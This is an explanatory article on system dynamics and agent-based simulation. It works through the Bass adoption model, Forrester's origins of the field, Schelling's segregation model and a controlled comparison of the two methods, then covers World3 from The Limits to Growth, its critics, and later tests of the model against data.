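# System dynamics and agent-based simulation models of AI futures

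## How system dynamics and agent-based models work

System dynamics and agent-based modelling are two methods for simulating how a social or economic process unfolds over time. A system dynamics model tracks totals for whole populations, such as all the firms that use a technology or all the computing hardware in service, and calculates step by step how those totals affect one another. An agent-based model gives each firm, worker or household its own rules, and their interactions produce the overall result. Both methods existed for decades before researchers applied them to the future of artificial intelligence (AI), including jobs, investment, taxation, a pause in development and races between developers. The spread of a new tool among firms is a small example that shows how both methods work.

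### Sampling a fixed formula

Many forecasts use neither method. Suppose an analyst wants to know how many of 1,000 firms will have bought an AI tool five years from now, and guesses that between 2% and 10% will buy it each year. The formula is 1,000 × yearly rate × 5. Monte Carlo sampling means running that formula many times, each time with a random rate from the range, and recording the results. If every rate in the range is equally likely, the results average 300 firms, and nine in ten fall between 120 and 480.

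That spread reflects only the analyst's uncertainty about the rate, and each draw still holds the rate constant for five years. The draws therefore leave out effects such as firms buying because a competitor bought, or suppliers running short and turning customers away. Drawing more rates won't add these effects, which require a model in which each year's result changes the next year's conditions.

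A modeller can also combine sampling with a system dynamics or agent-based model by drawing the inputs at random, running a whole simulation with them, and repeating the process.

### Stocks, flows and loops

A stock is an accumulated quantity, and a flow is the rate at which it rises or falls. Hayes (2012), in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, pictures tanks joined by pipes, with valves that respond to the levels elsewhere in the plumbing. The arithmetic for each tank is plain bookkeeping:

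new level = old level + length of step × (inflow − outflow)

Flows also depend on levels. A leaky bucket loses water faster when it is full, so the level and the flow affect each other. To handle this circular dependence, the computer calculates the flows from the current levels, uses them to update the levels, and repeats.

The standard teaching example is an equation for the spread of new products that Frank Bass published in 1969. Fibich and Levin (2023), in *Universal Bounds for Spreading on Networks*, give it in a form that translates directly to the 1,000 firms:

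new adopters per year = (p + q × share adopted) × firms left

The two parameters, numbers that the modeller sets, represent two reasons to adopt. The first, p, is outside influence such as advertising. At p = 0.02, this influence leads 2% of the remaining firms to adopt each year. The second, q, is imitation. At q = 0.4, a firm surrounded entirely by adopters would have a further 40% chance of adopting within the year. The model has two stocks (adopters and remaining firms) and one flow between them. Running it in yearly steps gives the following results.

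| Year | Chance that a remaining firm adopts | Firms left at the start | New adopters | Total adopters at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 1,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.8% | 980 | 27 | 47 |
| 3 | 3.9% | 953 | 37 | 85 |
| 6 | 9.9% | 802 | 79 | 277 |
| 9 | 21.1% | 522 | 110 | 588 |
| 12 | 33.4% | 216 | 72 | 856 |
| 15 | 39.7% | 57 | 22 | 966 |

Two feedback loops produce this pattern. The first is a reinforcing loop, a chain of effects that amplifies a change. More adopters lead to more imitation, which leads to more adopters. The second is a balancing loop, which counteracts a change, because each adoption leaves one fewer firm to win over. The slides for MIT OpenCourseWare's *Modeling Product Adoption & Diffusion* (2013) label the two loops "word of mouth" and "market saturation". Both operate from the start, but their relative strength changes. The turning point, derived from the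 equation, is a share of (q − p) / 2q, here 47.5%. The yearly flow of adopters grows below that share and shrinks above it. In the table, the flow peaks in year 9, which starts with 478 firms that have already adopted.

The length of the step affects the result. With yearly steps, the total after three years is 85 firms. With quarterly steps it is 101, and the exact solution of Bass's equation gives 107. The yearly total is too low because a firm that adopts in January influences nobody until the following January. Most system dynamics models have no exact solution to check against, so modellers shorten the step until the results stop changing.

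Monte Carlo sampling can also be applied to this model. The exact solution gives 595 adopters after ten years if q is 0.3, 758 if q is 0.4, and 874 if q is 0.5. Drawing q from that range produces a spread of outcomes, as it did for the fixed formula, but each run now includes imitation and saturation.

### Delays and overshoot

Bass's equation has no delay. A modeller can add one by inserting another stock, such as firms that have ordered the tool and are waiting for installation. If the wait averages six months, about a sixth of the waiting firms have the tool installed each month.

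Delays cause trouble when somebody acts on old information. If a supplier needs three years to build a plant, it might size the plant for the 110 orders placed in year 9, but only 72 firms place orders in year 12, when the plant opens. This is called overshoot, which is growth past a sustainable level because the signal to stop arrives late.

System dynamics began with a puzzle of this kind. Jay Forrester, an engineer who had worked on radar controls and early digital computers, joined the new management school at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1956. According to his paper *The beginning of system dynamics*, managers at General Electric could not understand why their appliance plants sometimes ran three or four shifts and a few years later laid off half their workers. Forrester asked how the company made its hiring and inventory decisions, then drew up columns for inventories,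 employees and orders on a notebook page and calculated them week by week in pencil. He found that the hiring rules alone could make employment swing even when incoming orders were constant, without the business cycle that seemed the obvious cause.

Colleagues soon wrote software to replace the hand calculations, and Forrester went from modeling companies to modeling cities and then the whole world. These models led to World3, the model used in *The Limits to Growth* (1972).

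### The same firms as agents

The model so far treats the 1,000 firms as a single pool, whereas an agent-based version tracks each one. Each firm has a list of contacts, which are the firms whose behaviour it notices. Every year, the computer calculates a probability of adoption for each firm that has not yet adopted, equal to p plus q times the share of its contacts that have. For a firm with ten contacts, three of them adopters, the probability is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.14. The computer then draws a random number between 0 and 1, and the firm adopts if the number is below 0.14. The program applies this rule to each firm and has no equation for the total number of adopters or for an S-shaped curve.

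Two runs of this model usually give different results because chance affects which firms adopt. Each of the 1,000 firms has a 2% chance of adopting in the first year, so the average is 20 adoptions, but about 19 runs in 20 produce between 12 and 29. These early differences then grow. If every firm has all the others as contacts, the expected number of new adopters in the second year is about 25 after a first year with 12, and about 31 after a first year with 29. Modellers therefore repeat the simulation hundreds or thousands of times and report the distribution of results.

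When every firm is in contact with every other, the average over many runs comes very close to Bass's equation. Niu proved in 2002 that the two agree in the limit of a very large population. *Compartmental Limit of Discrete Bass Models on Networks* (Fibich, Golan and Schochet, 2022) gives a new proof, which also shows that the gap shrinks in proportion to one over the number of agents. The gap is tiny for 1,000 firms but may not be for a market with four or five participants, which is one reason to be careful about averaging over a handful of AI developers.

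The larger discrepancy comes from the pattern of contacts. Suppose the firms form a ring in which each notices only its immediate neighbours, while p and q stay the same. A firm whose contacts have all adopted is influenced exactly as strongly as before, but the formula for a long ring gives about 437 adopters per thousand after ten years, compared with 758 when every firm is in contact with every other. Half the firms have adopted after roughly 11 years instead of 7.

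This happens because adopters who are clustered together waste some of their influence. If ten adopters sit side by side on the ring, the middle eight have only adopters for neighbours and nobody left to persuade, so the patch can grow only at its two ends. In a fully connected population, each of the ten would still be influencing every firm that had not adopted. Real contact networks fall somewhere between, but some influence is wasted in this way wherever a firm's contacts are also one another's contacts.

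Fibich and Levin proved that, if p and the total pull q are the same for every firm, a product on any network spreads at most as fast as in Bass's equation and at least as fast as in a population split into isolated pairs. For the 1,000 firms, the lower limit is about 295 adopters after ten years and the upper limit is 758. A modeller who knows the true p and q but not who watches whom cannot narrow the answer further. The width of this range depends on the ratio of q to p, which measures how much imitation matters relative to advertising. The ratio is 20 in this example, and is typically between 10 and 100 for products that spread mainly by word of mouth. When it is a tenth, the two limits are almost equal.

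Agent-based modelling also began on paper. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) laid out 35 stars and 35 zeros in a row in random order. Under his rule, a symbol moves if fewer than half of its eight nearest neighbours are of its own kind. The row sorts itself into long blocks of stars and zeros, which is more separation than the rule requires. How much such a result explains about real cities is disputed. Schelling thought a reader could repeat the exercise in five minutes. *Thomas C. Schelling and the Computer* (Hegselmann, 2012) reports that he worked on a table top and even warned against using computers for the analysis.

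*Thomas C. Schelling and James M. Sakoda* (Hegselmann, 2017) traces an earlier and more general checkerboard model than Schelling's to James Sakoda's 1949 doctoral dissertation. In Sakoda's model, members of two groups move about according to positive, neutral or negative attitudes towards each other, and segregation is one of several possible outcomes. Sakoda's full article appeared in 1971, one issue before Schelling's in the same journal, but drew almost no citations. Agent-based computer programs became established as computers got cheaper. A landmark was Sugarscape, the artificial society that Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell presented in 1996.

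### A controlled comparison

The cleanest test of whether the choice of method matters in practice is *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion* (Rahmandad and Sterman, 2008). They modelled an epidemic both ways with identical parameters, choosing an epidemic because contagion has the same reinforcing loop as imitation. People pass through four states: susceptible, exposed, infectious with symptoms, and removed (recovered or dead). The stock-and-flow version has one stock for each state. The agent-based version follows 200 people, two of them exposed at the start.

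They tried five patterns of contact. In the first, everybody could meet everybody. In the other four, each person had ten contacts on average. These contacts were either random, concentrated around a few highly connected hubs (a "scale-free" network), mostly local with occasional long-distance links (a "small world"), or strictly local, with people arranged in a ring and each meeting the five neighbours on either side. They simulated each pattern with identical people and with people who differed in how often they met others, and ran each of the ten combinations 1,000 times. The averages for identical people were as follows.

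| Version | Day of the peak | Share ill at the peak | Share ever infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock-and-flow model | 48 | 27.1% | 98% |
| Agents, everyone in contact | 49.8 | 29.1% | 97% |
| Agents, random contacts | 52.8 | 26.5% | 92% |
| Agents, scale-free | 60.6 | 24.6% | 92% |
| Agents, small world | 86.5 | 18.1% | 92% |
| Agents, ring | 84.4 | 9.3% | 65% |

Clustering slowed the spread here, as it does for the firms on a ring. When people differed from one another, the sociable ones caught the disease early, which brought the peak forward by about nine days on average. They also stopped being infectious early, which lowered the share ever infected by about ten percentage points. In 2% to 7% of runs, depending on the combination, the epidemic died out before reaching a tenth of the population, which cannot happen in the stock-and-flow model with these parameters.

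Rahmandad and Sterman nevertheless argue that many of the differences between the models are small compared with the variation due to chance. In the scale-free network with varied people, the agent-based model's average peak came on day 44, against day 48 in the stock-and-flow model, but 95% of individual agent-based runs peaked anywhere from day 4 to day 75. The stock-and-flow result fell inside the equivalent 95% band in all ten combinations for the timing of the peak, in six for its height, and in only three for the total infected. The bands are a lenient standard, though. On the ring with identical people, the stock-and-flow model's 98% infected falls inside the band even though the agent-based runs averaged 65%.

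A further experiment tested calibration, the choice of parameter values that make a model's output match known data. *Modeling Product Adoption and Diffusion* (Sterman, 2013), for example, has MIT students calibrate a model like Bass's to the market for video recorders. Rahmandad and Sterman treated 2,000 of their agent-based runs as real outbreaks and fitted the stock-and-flow model to each. It fitted closely, with a median R² of at least 0.985 in every combination, where 1 would be perfect, but the parameters were wrong. In the agent-based model, each case would infect about 4.1 others in a fully susceptible population, while the typical fit to the ring gave 1.6. The stock-and-flow model doesn't include the ring, so it could match a slow epidemic only if the disease was less contagious.

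A good fit therefore cannot replace validation, which means testing whether a model is good enough for its purpose, preferably on data not used in the calibration. The two versions can match the same history and still give different results when used to choose a policy.

They also added a feedback loop that both versions had lacked, in which people cut their contacts as confirmed cases rise. In the stock-and-flow model, this reduced the share of people ever infected from 98% to 19%. No change of network had a comparable effect. This is a reason for a modeller with limited time to add missing feedback loops before modelling people individually, though differences between individuals can still change a close decision. In the scale-free network, cutting contacts spared 75% of the population when people were identical and 59% when they varied. A quarantine whose cost fell between the values of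 those two benefits would be worthwhile only if people were identical.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to firms adopting AI tools. Rahmandad and Sterman left the adoption of innovations for later work, and two differences between adoption and epidemics seem important. Patients recover and stop infecting people, whereas adopters in Bass's model keep influencing others indefinitely. Advertising also keeps starting new clusters of adopters in places imitation has not reached. Adoption on a ring is therefore slow but eventually complete, while an epidemic on a ring can die out with a third of the population never infected.

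### Choosing between them

System dynamics is the natural choice when the answer depends on several feedback loops acting at once and there is little information about individuals. The models also need less computation. Rahmandad and Sterman's stock-and-flow epidemic model updates four quantities at any population size, while their agent-based version updates four per person plus all the contacts, so a modeller can test far more assumptions with the first in the same time. Agent-based models are worth the extra computation when the pattern of contacts affects the answer, is known from data, and stays stable over the period studied. They are also the obvious choice for studying what happens if a particular firm fails or a particular connection breaks. A model can have both many loops and many agents, and the only limit is the time it takes to build, run and understand.

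When a stock-and-flow model and an agent-based model disagree, the cause may be their inputs rather than the method. In the early 2000s, a stock-and-flow model of a smallpox attack favoured vaccinating a whole city, while an agent-based model by Halloran and colleagues favoured tracing and vaccinating the contacts of the sick. Halloran's group attributed the difference to the stock-and-flow model's assumption that everyone mixes with everyone. But when Kaplan, Craft and Wein, who had built that model, reran it with the other team's vaccination rates, population and attack size, it closely reproduced the agent-based results.

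## World3, the model behind The Limits to Growth, and its first critics

World3 is a system dynamics model of the world from 1900 to 2100. It links population, farming, industry, natural resources and pollution. In its published runs, growth ends in collapse unless people deliberately hold population and investment down.

The project began with the Club of Rome, an informal group of scientists, officials and industrialists that the Italian manager Aurelio Peccei brought together in 1968. Jay Forrester spoke at the group's meeting in Bern in June 1970. As Hayes recounts, Forrester sketched a model of the world's economy and environment on the flight home and had a working version, World2, a few weeks later. He published it in *World Dynamics* (1971) but chose to work without the Club's sponsorship. Dennis Meadows, a former student of Forrester's, led the Club's project instead, and a team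 of 17 expanded World2 into World3. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) explained the results to general readers and sold 10 million copies.

### Five sectors and two growth loops

The population sector of World3 divides everyone into four age groups, with flows for births, ageing and deaths. Agriculture has a stock of farmland, which grows when people clear new land and shrinks through erosion and building. Industry has a stock of capital, which represents factories and machines and is measured in dollars. The resource sector treats coal, oil, iron and every other nonrenewable material as a single stock, which can only fall. Pollution is also a single stock, which represents long-lived poisons such as lead, mercury and stable pesticides.

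Two reinforcing loops drive growth. People have children who grow up and have children, and factories make the machines that equip more factories. Two balancing loops counter this growth, as people die and capital wears out. Industry also supplies tractors and fertiliser, which raise food output, and better-fed people live longer. But industry pollutes, which shortens lives and harms crops. As incomes rise, parents want fewer children, though this adjustment may take a generation or two.

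### The standard run

The standard run assumes no great change in human values or in how the world economy works. Population rises from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 3.5 billion in 1970, roughly as it did in reality. By 1970 people have used only about 5% of the resources that existed in 1900, and the rest would last 250 years at the 1970 rate of use. But industry and population collapse before the middle of the 21st century.

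The cause is mining, which takes up more of the world's capital as the best deposits run out and leaves less for making everything else. Suppose, using invented figures, that the world has 100 units of capital, of which 7 wear out each year. Every 100 units outside mining produce 40 units of goods a year, and a quarter of those goods become new capital. If mining occupies 5 units, the other 95 produce 38 units of goods, 9.5 of them become new capital, and the stock grows by 2.5. If mining occupies 50 units, the other 50 produce only 5 units of new capital, and the stock shrinks by 2. Farms and hospitals then lose the fertiliser and equipment they depend on. Population keeps rising until hunger and poor health care push up the death rate.

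Population overshoots in this way because the model contains long delays. Children take about 15 years to reach childbearing age, so a population can keep growing for up to 70 years after average family size drops below two children. Some cancer-causing pollutants take up to 20 years to produce symptoms. Such delays matter little when growth is slow but a great deal when a stock doubles every few decades.

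### Why more resources do not prevent the collapse

Meadows and colleagues then doubled the resources. The model still collapsed, this time because of pollution.

A short calculation shows why the extra resources help so little. If use grows at a steady rate g, and the stock would last S years at today's rate of use, it actually lasts

years = ln(1 + g × S) / g

With growth of 4% a year, a 250-year supply lasts about 60 years and a 500-year supply lasts about 76, so doubling the supply adds only 16 years. During those 16 years, industry and its annual pollution almost double. In World3, the emissions exceed what the environment can absorb, the stock of pollution rises sharply, and people die from pollution and lack of food.

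The team went on adding technologies, most of them starting in 1975, and each time growth ran into another limit.

| Changes to the standard run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| None | Resource depletion |
| Resources doubled | Pollution |
| Resources doubled; recycling cuts the need for new material to a quarter | Pollution |
| Both resource changes; pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage, after farmland runs out |
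| Resource and pollution changes; crop yields doubled | Pollution, because industry soon produces four times as much |
| Resource and pollution changes; perfect birth control | Food shortage, about 20 years later than without birth control |
| All of these changes together | Erosion of farmland, resource depletion and pollution at once |

### Inside the equations

Hayes translated the original World3 program line by line into JavaScript to see how its parts fitted together. Of its roughly 150 equations, 12 update stocks and 21 set flows, and these 33 must follow strict bookkeeping rules. The rest, where Hayes found most of the complexity, carry information between parts of the model and can take almost any mathematical form. For example, hospitals and other services affect the death rate through a chain of about a dozen steps that includes a 20-year delay. The program also contains more than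 400 constants, starting values and table entries, which the World3 team had to supply from data or judgement.

The calculation of life expectancy shows how much a model's results can depend on small choices. Food, health services, pollution and crowding all affect life expectancy, and a modeller can either add their effects or multiply them. In an invented example, the baseline is 30 years, good food raises it by 40% and good health services raise it by 60%. Adding the effects gives 60 years and multiplying them gives 67, so the choice makes little difference when conditions are good. If pollution also lowers it by 50%, adding gives 45 years but multiplying gives 34, a much deadlier crisis. In Hayes's more extreme example, the health services factor falls to zero, which removes one term from a sum but reduces a product to zero. World3 multiplies the effects but keeps the result between 20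 and 80 years. Hayes describes this as one of many such decisions buried in the model and doesn't call it wrong.

Some of the effect sizes were also guesses. Meadows and colleagues had very little data on how global pollution shortens lives. They tried several curves, found that the choice did not change the overall pattern, and settled on one in which ten times the current pollution does almost no harm and a hundred times does a great deal. From tests like this they concluded that the feedback loops matter much more than the numbers, and that different numbers might change the date of a collapse but would not turn it into steady growth.

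### The objection about data

The economist William Nordhaus attacked World2 in a 1973 *Economic Journal* paper subtitled "Measurement Without Data". World2 had 43 variables, and Nordhaus's central charge was that "not a single relationship or variable" came from data or empirical studies. Ugo Bardi, a chemist who defends *The Limits to Growth*, quotes this charge in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018).

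Nordhaus plotted birth rates against income for several countries, and the data did not match the relation that World2 assumed. Forrester, Low and Mass replied in *Policy Sciences* in 1974 that the comparison was invalid because Nordhaus had taken a single equation and held food, crowding and pollution constant, while the real data reflected changes in all three. When they ran the whole model, its birth rates moved with income in broadly the same way as the historical data.

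Nordhaus also complained that in World2, doubling the number of blast furnaces and ore fields would quadruple iron output. Bardi argues in Resilience that the model's other equations would correct this, but he doesn't present a simulation run to prove it.

The reply seems right about birth rates, but it doesn't answer the general complaint. A model can follow a historical trend even when some of its parts are wrong, as happened when Rahmandad and Sterman fitted a stock-and-flow model to epidemics on a ring network. Nordhaus later made the charge more mildly in *Lethal Model 2* (1992), writing that the World3 team had apparently calibrated some equations to data, including the population equation, but had not tried to estimate the equations for human behaviour statistically.

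A group at the University of Sussex raised the same issue in a 1973 book, published internationally as *Models of Doom*. *Modelling innovation as toxic (techno-economic) positivity* (MacNeil, 2025) quotes two members of the group, Cole and Curnow, who argued that without firm evidence, any relation the model assumed between pollution, farming and industry had to be arbitrary. The World3 team replied that the Sussex group was attacking "the straw man of perfection" and that society had to act on the best models it had. This is a fair defence of using a rough model, but it gives no reason to trust any particular guess in it.

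### The objection about prices and technical progress

Economists also thought World3 left out the main ways an economy responds to scarcity. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, so manufacturers use less of it, recycle more or switch to a substitute. Engineers also keep finding ways to get more out of each tonne.

World3 did include some technical progress. According to the 2004 edition of *The Limits to Growth*, which MacNeil quotes, the original model already included advances in health care, birth control and farming, and the discovery and substitution of resources. Recycling, pollution control and unusually large gains in crop yields were instead single-step changes that the user could switch on in a chosen year. Like doubling the resources, a single step helps only until growth overtakes it.

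The Sussex group instead added continuous progress throughout the model and reported that this had the effect of "indefinitely postponing the catastrophes". The formula for the life of a resource shows how this can happen. Suppose output grows by 4% a year but needs 3% less material per unit each year. Use then grows by only 1% a year, and the 250-year supply lasts about 125 years instead of 60. If the saving is 5% a year, use shrinks by 1% a year and the resource never runs out, because all future use adds up to just 100 years' worth at today's rate.

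The World3 team did not dispute the arithmetic, but answered that anyone who puts "exponential technologies" into a model will get exponential growth out of it. In their view, technology costs money, arrives late and can do harm, and society has to decide to develop it. The 2004 edition added that its authors did not believe the necessary advances would come by themselves or from the market alone.

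The disagreement is therefore about what causes improvement and how long it can last. On materials, events favoured Sussex for at least the first two decades. The World3 team lowered the model's resource use per unit of output for *Beyond the Limits*, the 1992 sequel, because, as Nordhaus notes, actual use had fallen. But to avoid a collapse, improvement has to keep up with growth for as long as growth continues, in pollution and farming as well as in materials.

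### Nordhaus's second look

Nordhaus responded to *Beyond the Limits* by boiling the argument down to a small growth model. Output depends on labour, capital, land and natural resources. The amount of land is fixed, and people use up a constant percentage of the remaining resources each year. Output per person can still grow as long as

technical progress > (land share + resource share) × population growth + resource share × depletion rate

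Nordhaus set the shares of land and resources at 0.1 each, meaning that a 1% increase in either input raises output by 0.1%. He set population growth at 1% a year and resource depletion at 0.5%. Under these assumptions, technical progress has to exceed 0.25% a year. In developed countries it had historically been between 1% and 2%.

This result counts against the claim that World3's feedback loops matter more than its numbers. In Nordhaus's model, living standards grow without limit if technical progress is slightly above the threshold and dwindle away if it is slightly below. Doubling the initial stock of resources does not change the threshold. Nordhaus therefore thought the test runs in *The Limits to Growth* proved little, because they changed the quantities but left out the continuous progress that would have changed the outcome.

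Nordhaus's optimistic result assumes that other inputs can always replace a scarce resource. If production needs some minimum amount of the resource and no technology reduces that need, output eventually falls as fast as the resource does. Nordhaus called this a "lethal condition" and listed three more: land that is essential for food, a population that grows whenever incomes rise, and pollution that rises in step with output until it reaches a catastrophic level. Any one of these four conditions ends the growth of living standards without the right kind of technical progress.

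Nordhaus conceded that the dispute was empirical. He wrote that critics would have gone too far if they had claimed that the pessimistic scenario could not happen. Prices can signal an absolute scarcity but cannot prevent it. He was also less confident about pollution than about materials, since polluters often pay nothing for the damage unless a government charges them, and legislators had shown little interest in doing so. This matters because pollution ends growth in World3 once resources are plentiful.

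### Scenarios or predictions

Defenders of the model often say that its critics mistook scenarios for forecasts. In *New truths begin as heresies*, Lane (2019) insists that neither *World Dynamics* nor *The Limits to Growth* made forecasts, and that readers easily mistake such work for forecasting no matter how clear the disclaimers are.

The Limits to Growth disclaimed precise prediction. Meadows and colleagues wrote that they wanted to find the world's "behavior modes", such as smooth levelling off, oscillation or collapse, and compared this to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will come down without knowing where it will land. They left the vertical scales off their graphs and kept the time axis vague. They also warned that each run was valid only until growth stopped, because people would surely change their behaviour during a collapse.

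The conclusions in *The Limits to Growth* are much bolder. Near the start, the book states that, on present trends, the world will reach the limits to growth within a hundred years, and that the most probable result is a sudden and uncontrollable decline in population and industry. Yet that decline is in the part of the graphs that the book treats as invalid. After the standard run, it adds that, without a major change in the present system, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest".

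The disclaimer is reasonable for the individual curves. Anyone who reads the population of 2030 off a graph is misusing it. But the main conclusion is a forecast with a deadline and a condition. The condition is vague enough to make the forecast hard to refute, since a "major change" might explain any growth that continued past 2072. Researchers have still compared the curves with later data.

Forrester and the World3 team also offered the models as a guide to policy. In the 1970s Forrester advised a congressional committee that governments should curtail investment in industry and food production to slow population growth. *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World* (Allen, 1975), a critique published by the RAND Corporation, concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how appropriate their model was. Hayes agrees that exponential growth cannot last, but considers World3 "more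 a polemical tool than a scientific instrument" and argues that a model must be very rigorous to justify a policy as painful as the one Forrester proposed.

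## How World3 compares with fifty years of data

Since 2008, several researchers have compared World3's curves with real data. They agree that the model tracked the growth of population, food and industry fairly well, but disagree about which scenario fits best. Almost all their data come from years when the model's curves were still rising, so the comparisons provide little evidence about the collapse that critics dispute. More recent figures show that world industry kept growing well past the point where it starts to decline in the standard run.

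### Measuring the gap

The comparisons share one main measure of error:

error = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of data

Suppose the data for three successive dates are 100, 110 and 120, and the model gives 100, 115 and 130. The squared gaps are 0, 25 and 100, which average about 42. The square root is about 6.5, and dividing that by the average of the data, 110, gives an error of about 0.06, or 6%.

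Some of the studies also compare the model's value and rate of change with the data at the end of the series. Here the model's final value is 8% too high, and its last rise is 50% too large (15 instead of 10). The gap in the rate of change is less stable than the gap in value, because one new data point can change it greatly.

### The 1972 scenarios

Turner (2008), in *A Comparison of the Limits to Growth with Thirty Years of Reality*, compared three runs of the original model with data for 1970 to 2000: the standard run; "comprehensive technology", which adds recycling, pollution control, higher crop yields and birth control; and "stabilized world", which adds deliberate limits on population and industry. Turner scaled most of the data to equal the model in 1970, so the gaps in 2000 show how far the two had diverged. A positive figure means the model was too high.

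| Variable | Standard run | Comprehensive technology | Stabilized world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | 15% | 5% | −30% |
| Death rate | 40% | −10% | 0% |
| Food per head | −5% | 100% | 25% |
| Industrial output per head | 5% | 35% | 10% |
| Services per head | −5% to 30% | 35% to 80% | 45% to 90% |
| Resources remaining | −25% to −5% | 0% to 30% | −10% to 20% |
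| Pollution | 15% | −55% | −55% |

The standard run was the closest to the data overall. It got a perfect score on population because it overestimated both births and deaths, and the two errors cancelled out.

The figures for resources are even less informative, because nobody knows how much fossil fuel the Earth started with. Turner used a low estimate of 60,000 exajoules and a high one of 150,000, which imply that people had used between 9% and 24% of the total by 2000. The standard run falls just outside that range, with about 5% less remaining than the low estimate implies, and the other two runs fall within it. The range is too wide to closely test the runs' projections of resource depletion, which causes the standard run's collapse.

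The other two runs also had little chance of fitting the data best, because they assume sweeping changes from 1975 onwards that no government made. Turner accepts that the comparison tests the scenarios as much as the model. He left out the run with doubled resources and no other changes, which would have been a more serious alternative to the standard run. In *Is Global Collapse Imminent?*, Turner (2014) extended most of the data to 2010 and again favoured the standard run over the same two alternatives.

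### The 2004 version

*Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) compared data on ten variables with scenarios from World3-03, the version of the model from the 2004 book. It included the run with doubled resources as "business as usual 2". Two of the variables, human welfare and the ecological footprint, were new. To count as the closest fit for a variable, a scenario had to be within 20% of the data in value and within 50% in rate of change. Tied scenarios each got a point.

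The article is based on a master's thesis, *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020), which Herrington wrote under an earlier name. The thesis also repeated the comparison with the 1972 version of the model, without the doubled-resources run or the two new variables.

| Scenario | How growth ends | Points, 2004 version | Points, 1972 version | Points in Turner's 2014 comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
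| Business as usual (standard run) | Collapse from resource depletion | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Business as usual 2 | Collapse from pollution | 6 | – | – |
| Comprehensive technology | Moderate decline (2004 version) | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Stabilized world | Levels off | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| No scenario close enough | – | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The standard run no longer fit the data best even in the 1972 version of the model, so the change of model cannot be the only reason. Newer data and partly different data series must also have contributed.

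The lead of the two new best-fitting scenarios is fragile. On human welfare, comprehensive technology counted as the best fit because its rate of change was only 40% too low, while business as usual 2 exceeded the allowed error at 62%. The two scenarios barely diverge before 2020. Business as usual 2 ends in collapse and comprehensive technology in a mild decline, and Herrington concluded that the data could not yet distinguish between them.

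By the second half of the 2010s, food per head and welfare were falling in the business-as-usual scenario and industrial output per head had roughly stopped growing, while all three were still rising in reality. The gap between the modelled and real rates of change was −342% for food per head, −152% for welfare, and −107% or −90% for industrial output per head, depending on the data series. When the real variable is rising, a gap below −100% means that the modelled one is falling. Food per head was falling in all four scenarios. The percentages are large partly because the real changes were small, and the modelled levels were still within about 15% of the data. But these are some of the few data points that bear on the turn from growth to decline, and they go against the model.

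### Refitting the model

In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues looked for parameter values that would bring World3-03 closer to the data. They chose 35 parameters to vary and eight data series to fit, most of which cover 50 years. Their program started from the settings of the business as usual 2 scenario. It tried 60 values for a parameter, from half to one and a half times its starting value, while holding the others fixed. It kept the value that fit best, moved on to other parameters, and repeated the process until the error stopped shrinking.

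The total error, a weighted average, fell from 0.3318 in the standard run to 0.2719, or by 18%. The improvement was uneven.

| Data series | Error in the standard run | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 0.021 | 0.018 |
| Industrial output | 0.806 | 0.474 |
| Food per head | 1.059 | 1.108 |
| Pollution | 0.675 | 0.337 |
| Resources | 0.703 | 0.757 |
| Services per head | 0.929 | 0.619 |
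| Human welfare | 0.089 | 0.178 |
| Ecological footprint | 0.462 | 0.343 |

The fit got worse for food, resources and human welfare, and the error for welfare doubled. A collapse would damage food and welfare, and resource depletion causes the collapse in the refitted model.

The table contains two kinds of error. For population, welfare and the footprint, Nebel and colleagues compared levels. For the other five variables, they compared yearly growth rates because the model and the data use different units. Two people whose pay rises by 3% a year match perfectly on this measure, even if one earns ten times as much as the other. The population error of 0.018 is about 2% of the number of people. The food error of 1.108 means that the typical miss in yearly growth was larger than the average growth, which is a poor fit.

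A search that changes one parameter at a time can stop at a point where no single change helps, although changing several parameters together would. Nebel and colleagues acknowledge this, and found that their result depended on where the search began. When they started with the standard run's initial stock of resources, the final estimate was slightly below that value. When they started with double that stock, the estimate was between the two starting values. The data therefore do not precisely determine the initial resource stock, which affects whether resource depletion or pollution ends growth in the model.

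Some of the fitted values are also hard to believe. The share of working-age people in the labour force rose from 75% to 102%, which is impossible. The delay before pollution takes effect rose from 20 years to more than 110. Parameters that change this much probably compensate for faults elsewhere in the model or the data.

The refitted model still overshoots and collapses. Food peaks higher and a few years later than in the standard run, industrial output peaks higher but slightly earlier, and pollution peaks about 50 years later. Nebel and colleagues date the start of the collapse to between 2024 and 2030. They got the same pattern when they changed the weights and the starting values. The collapse therefore looks robust to the choice of parameters, but every variant kept World3's equations, which most of the critics objected to.

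### Stand-ins for pollution and resources

No agency publishes figures that match World3's all-inclusive stocks of pollution and nonrenewable resources. All the researchers used carbon dioxide in the air as a stand-in for pollution, and Herrington added discarded plastic. The choice matters because, in the business-as-usual scenario, the model's pollution was 20% too low compared with plastic but 64% too high compared with carbon dioxide.

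The published studies used fossil fuels to represent resources in World3. Turner assumed that metals would never run short, as a concession to the model's critics. Nebel and colleagues used yearly fossil fuel consumption, which is hard to interpret because it may fall when fuel becomes scarce or when people switch to solar power. These are opposite cases in World3, since Turner points out that replacing fossil fuels with renewable energy is broadly equivalent to having unlimited resources.

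### Testing the rise to learn about the fall

The most serious weakness of the comparison, which would remain even with perfect data, is that resource depletion and pollution have little effect in World3 until they pass a threshold, so data from before then barely test those parts of the model. Mining takes 5% of the world's capital until about half the resources are gone, then its share climbs steeply to about 60% when a quarter are left. Pollution shortens lives by 10% at 40 times its 1970 level, but by 2000 the carbon dioxide measure had reached only 2.7 times the 1970 level.

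The parts of World3 that cause the collapse had almost no effect on its output up to 2000, the period Turner first tested, so a version without them would have produced nearly the same curves. Turner acknowledged this and wrote that full confirmation would require either the collapse itself or independent evidence that the model's thresholds were about right.

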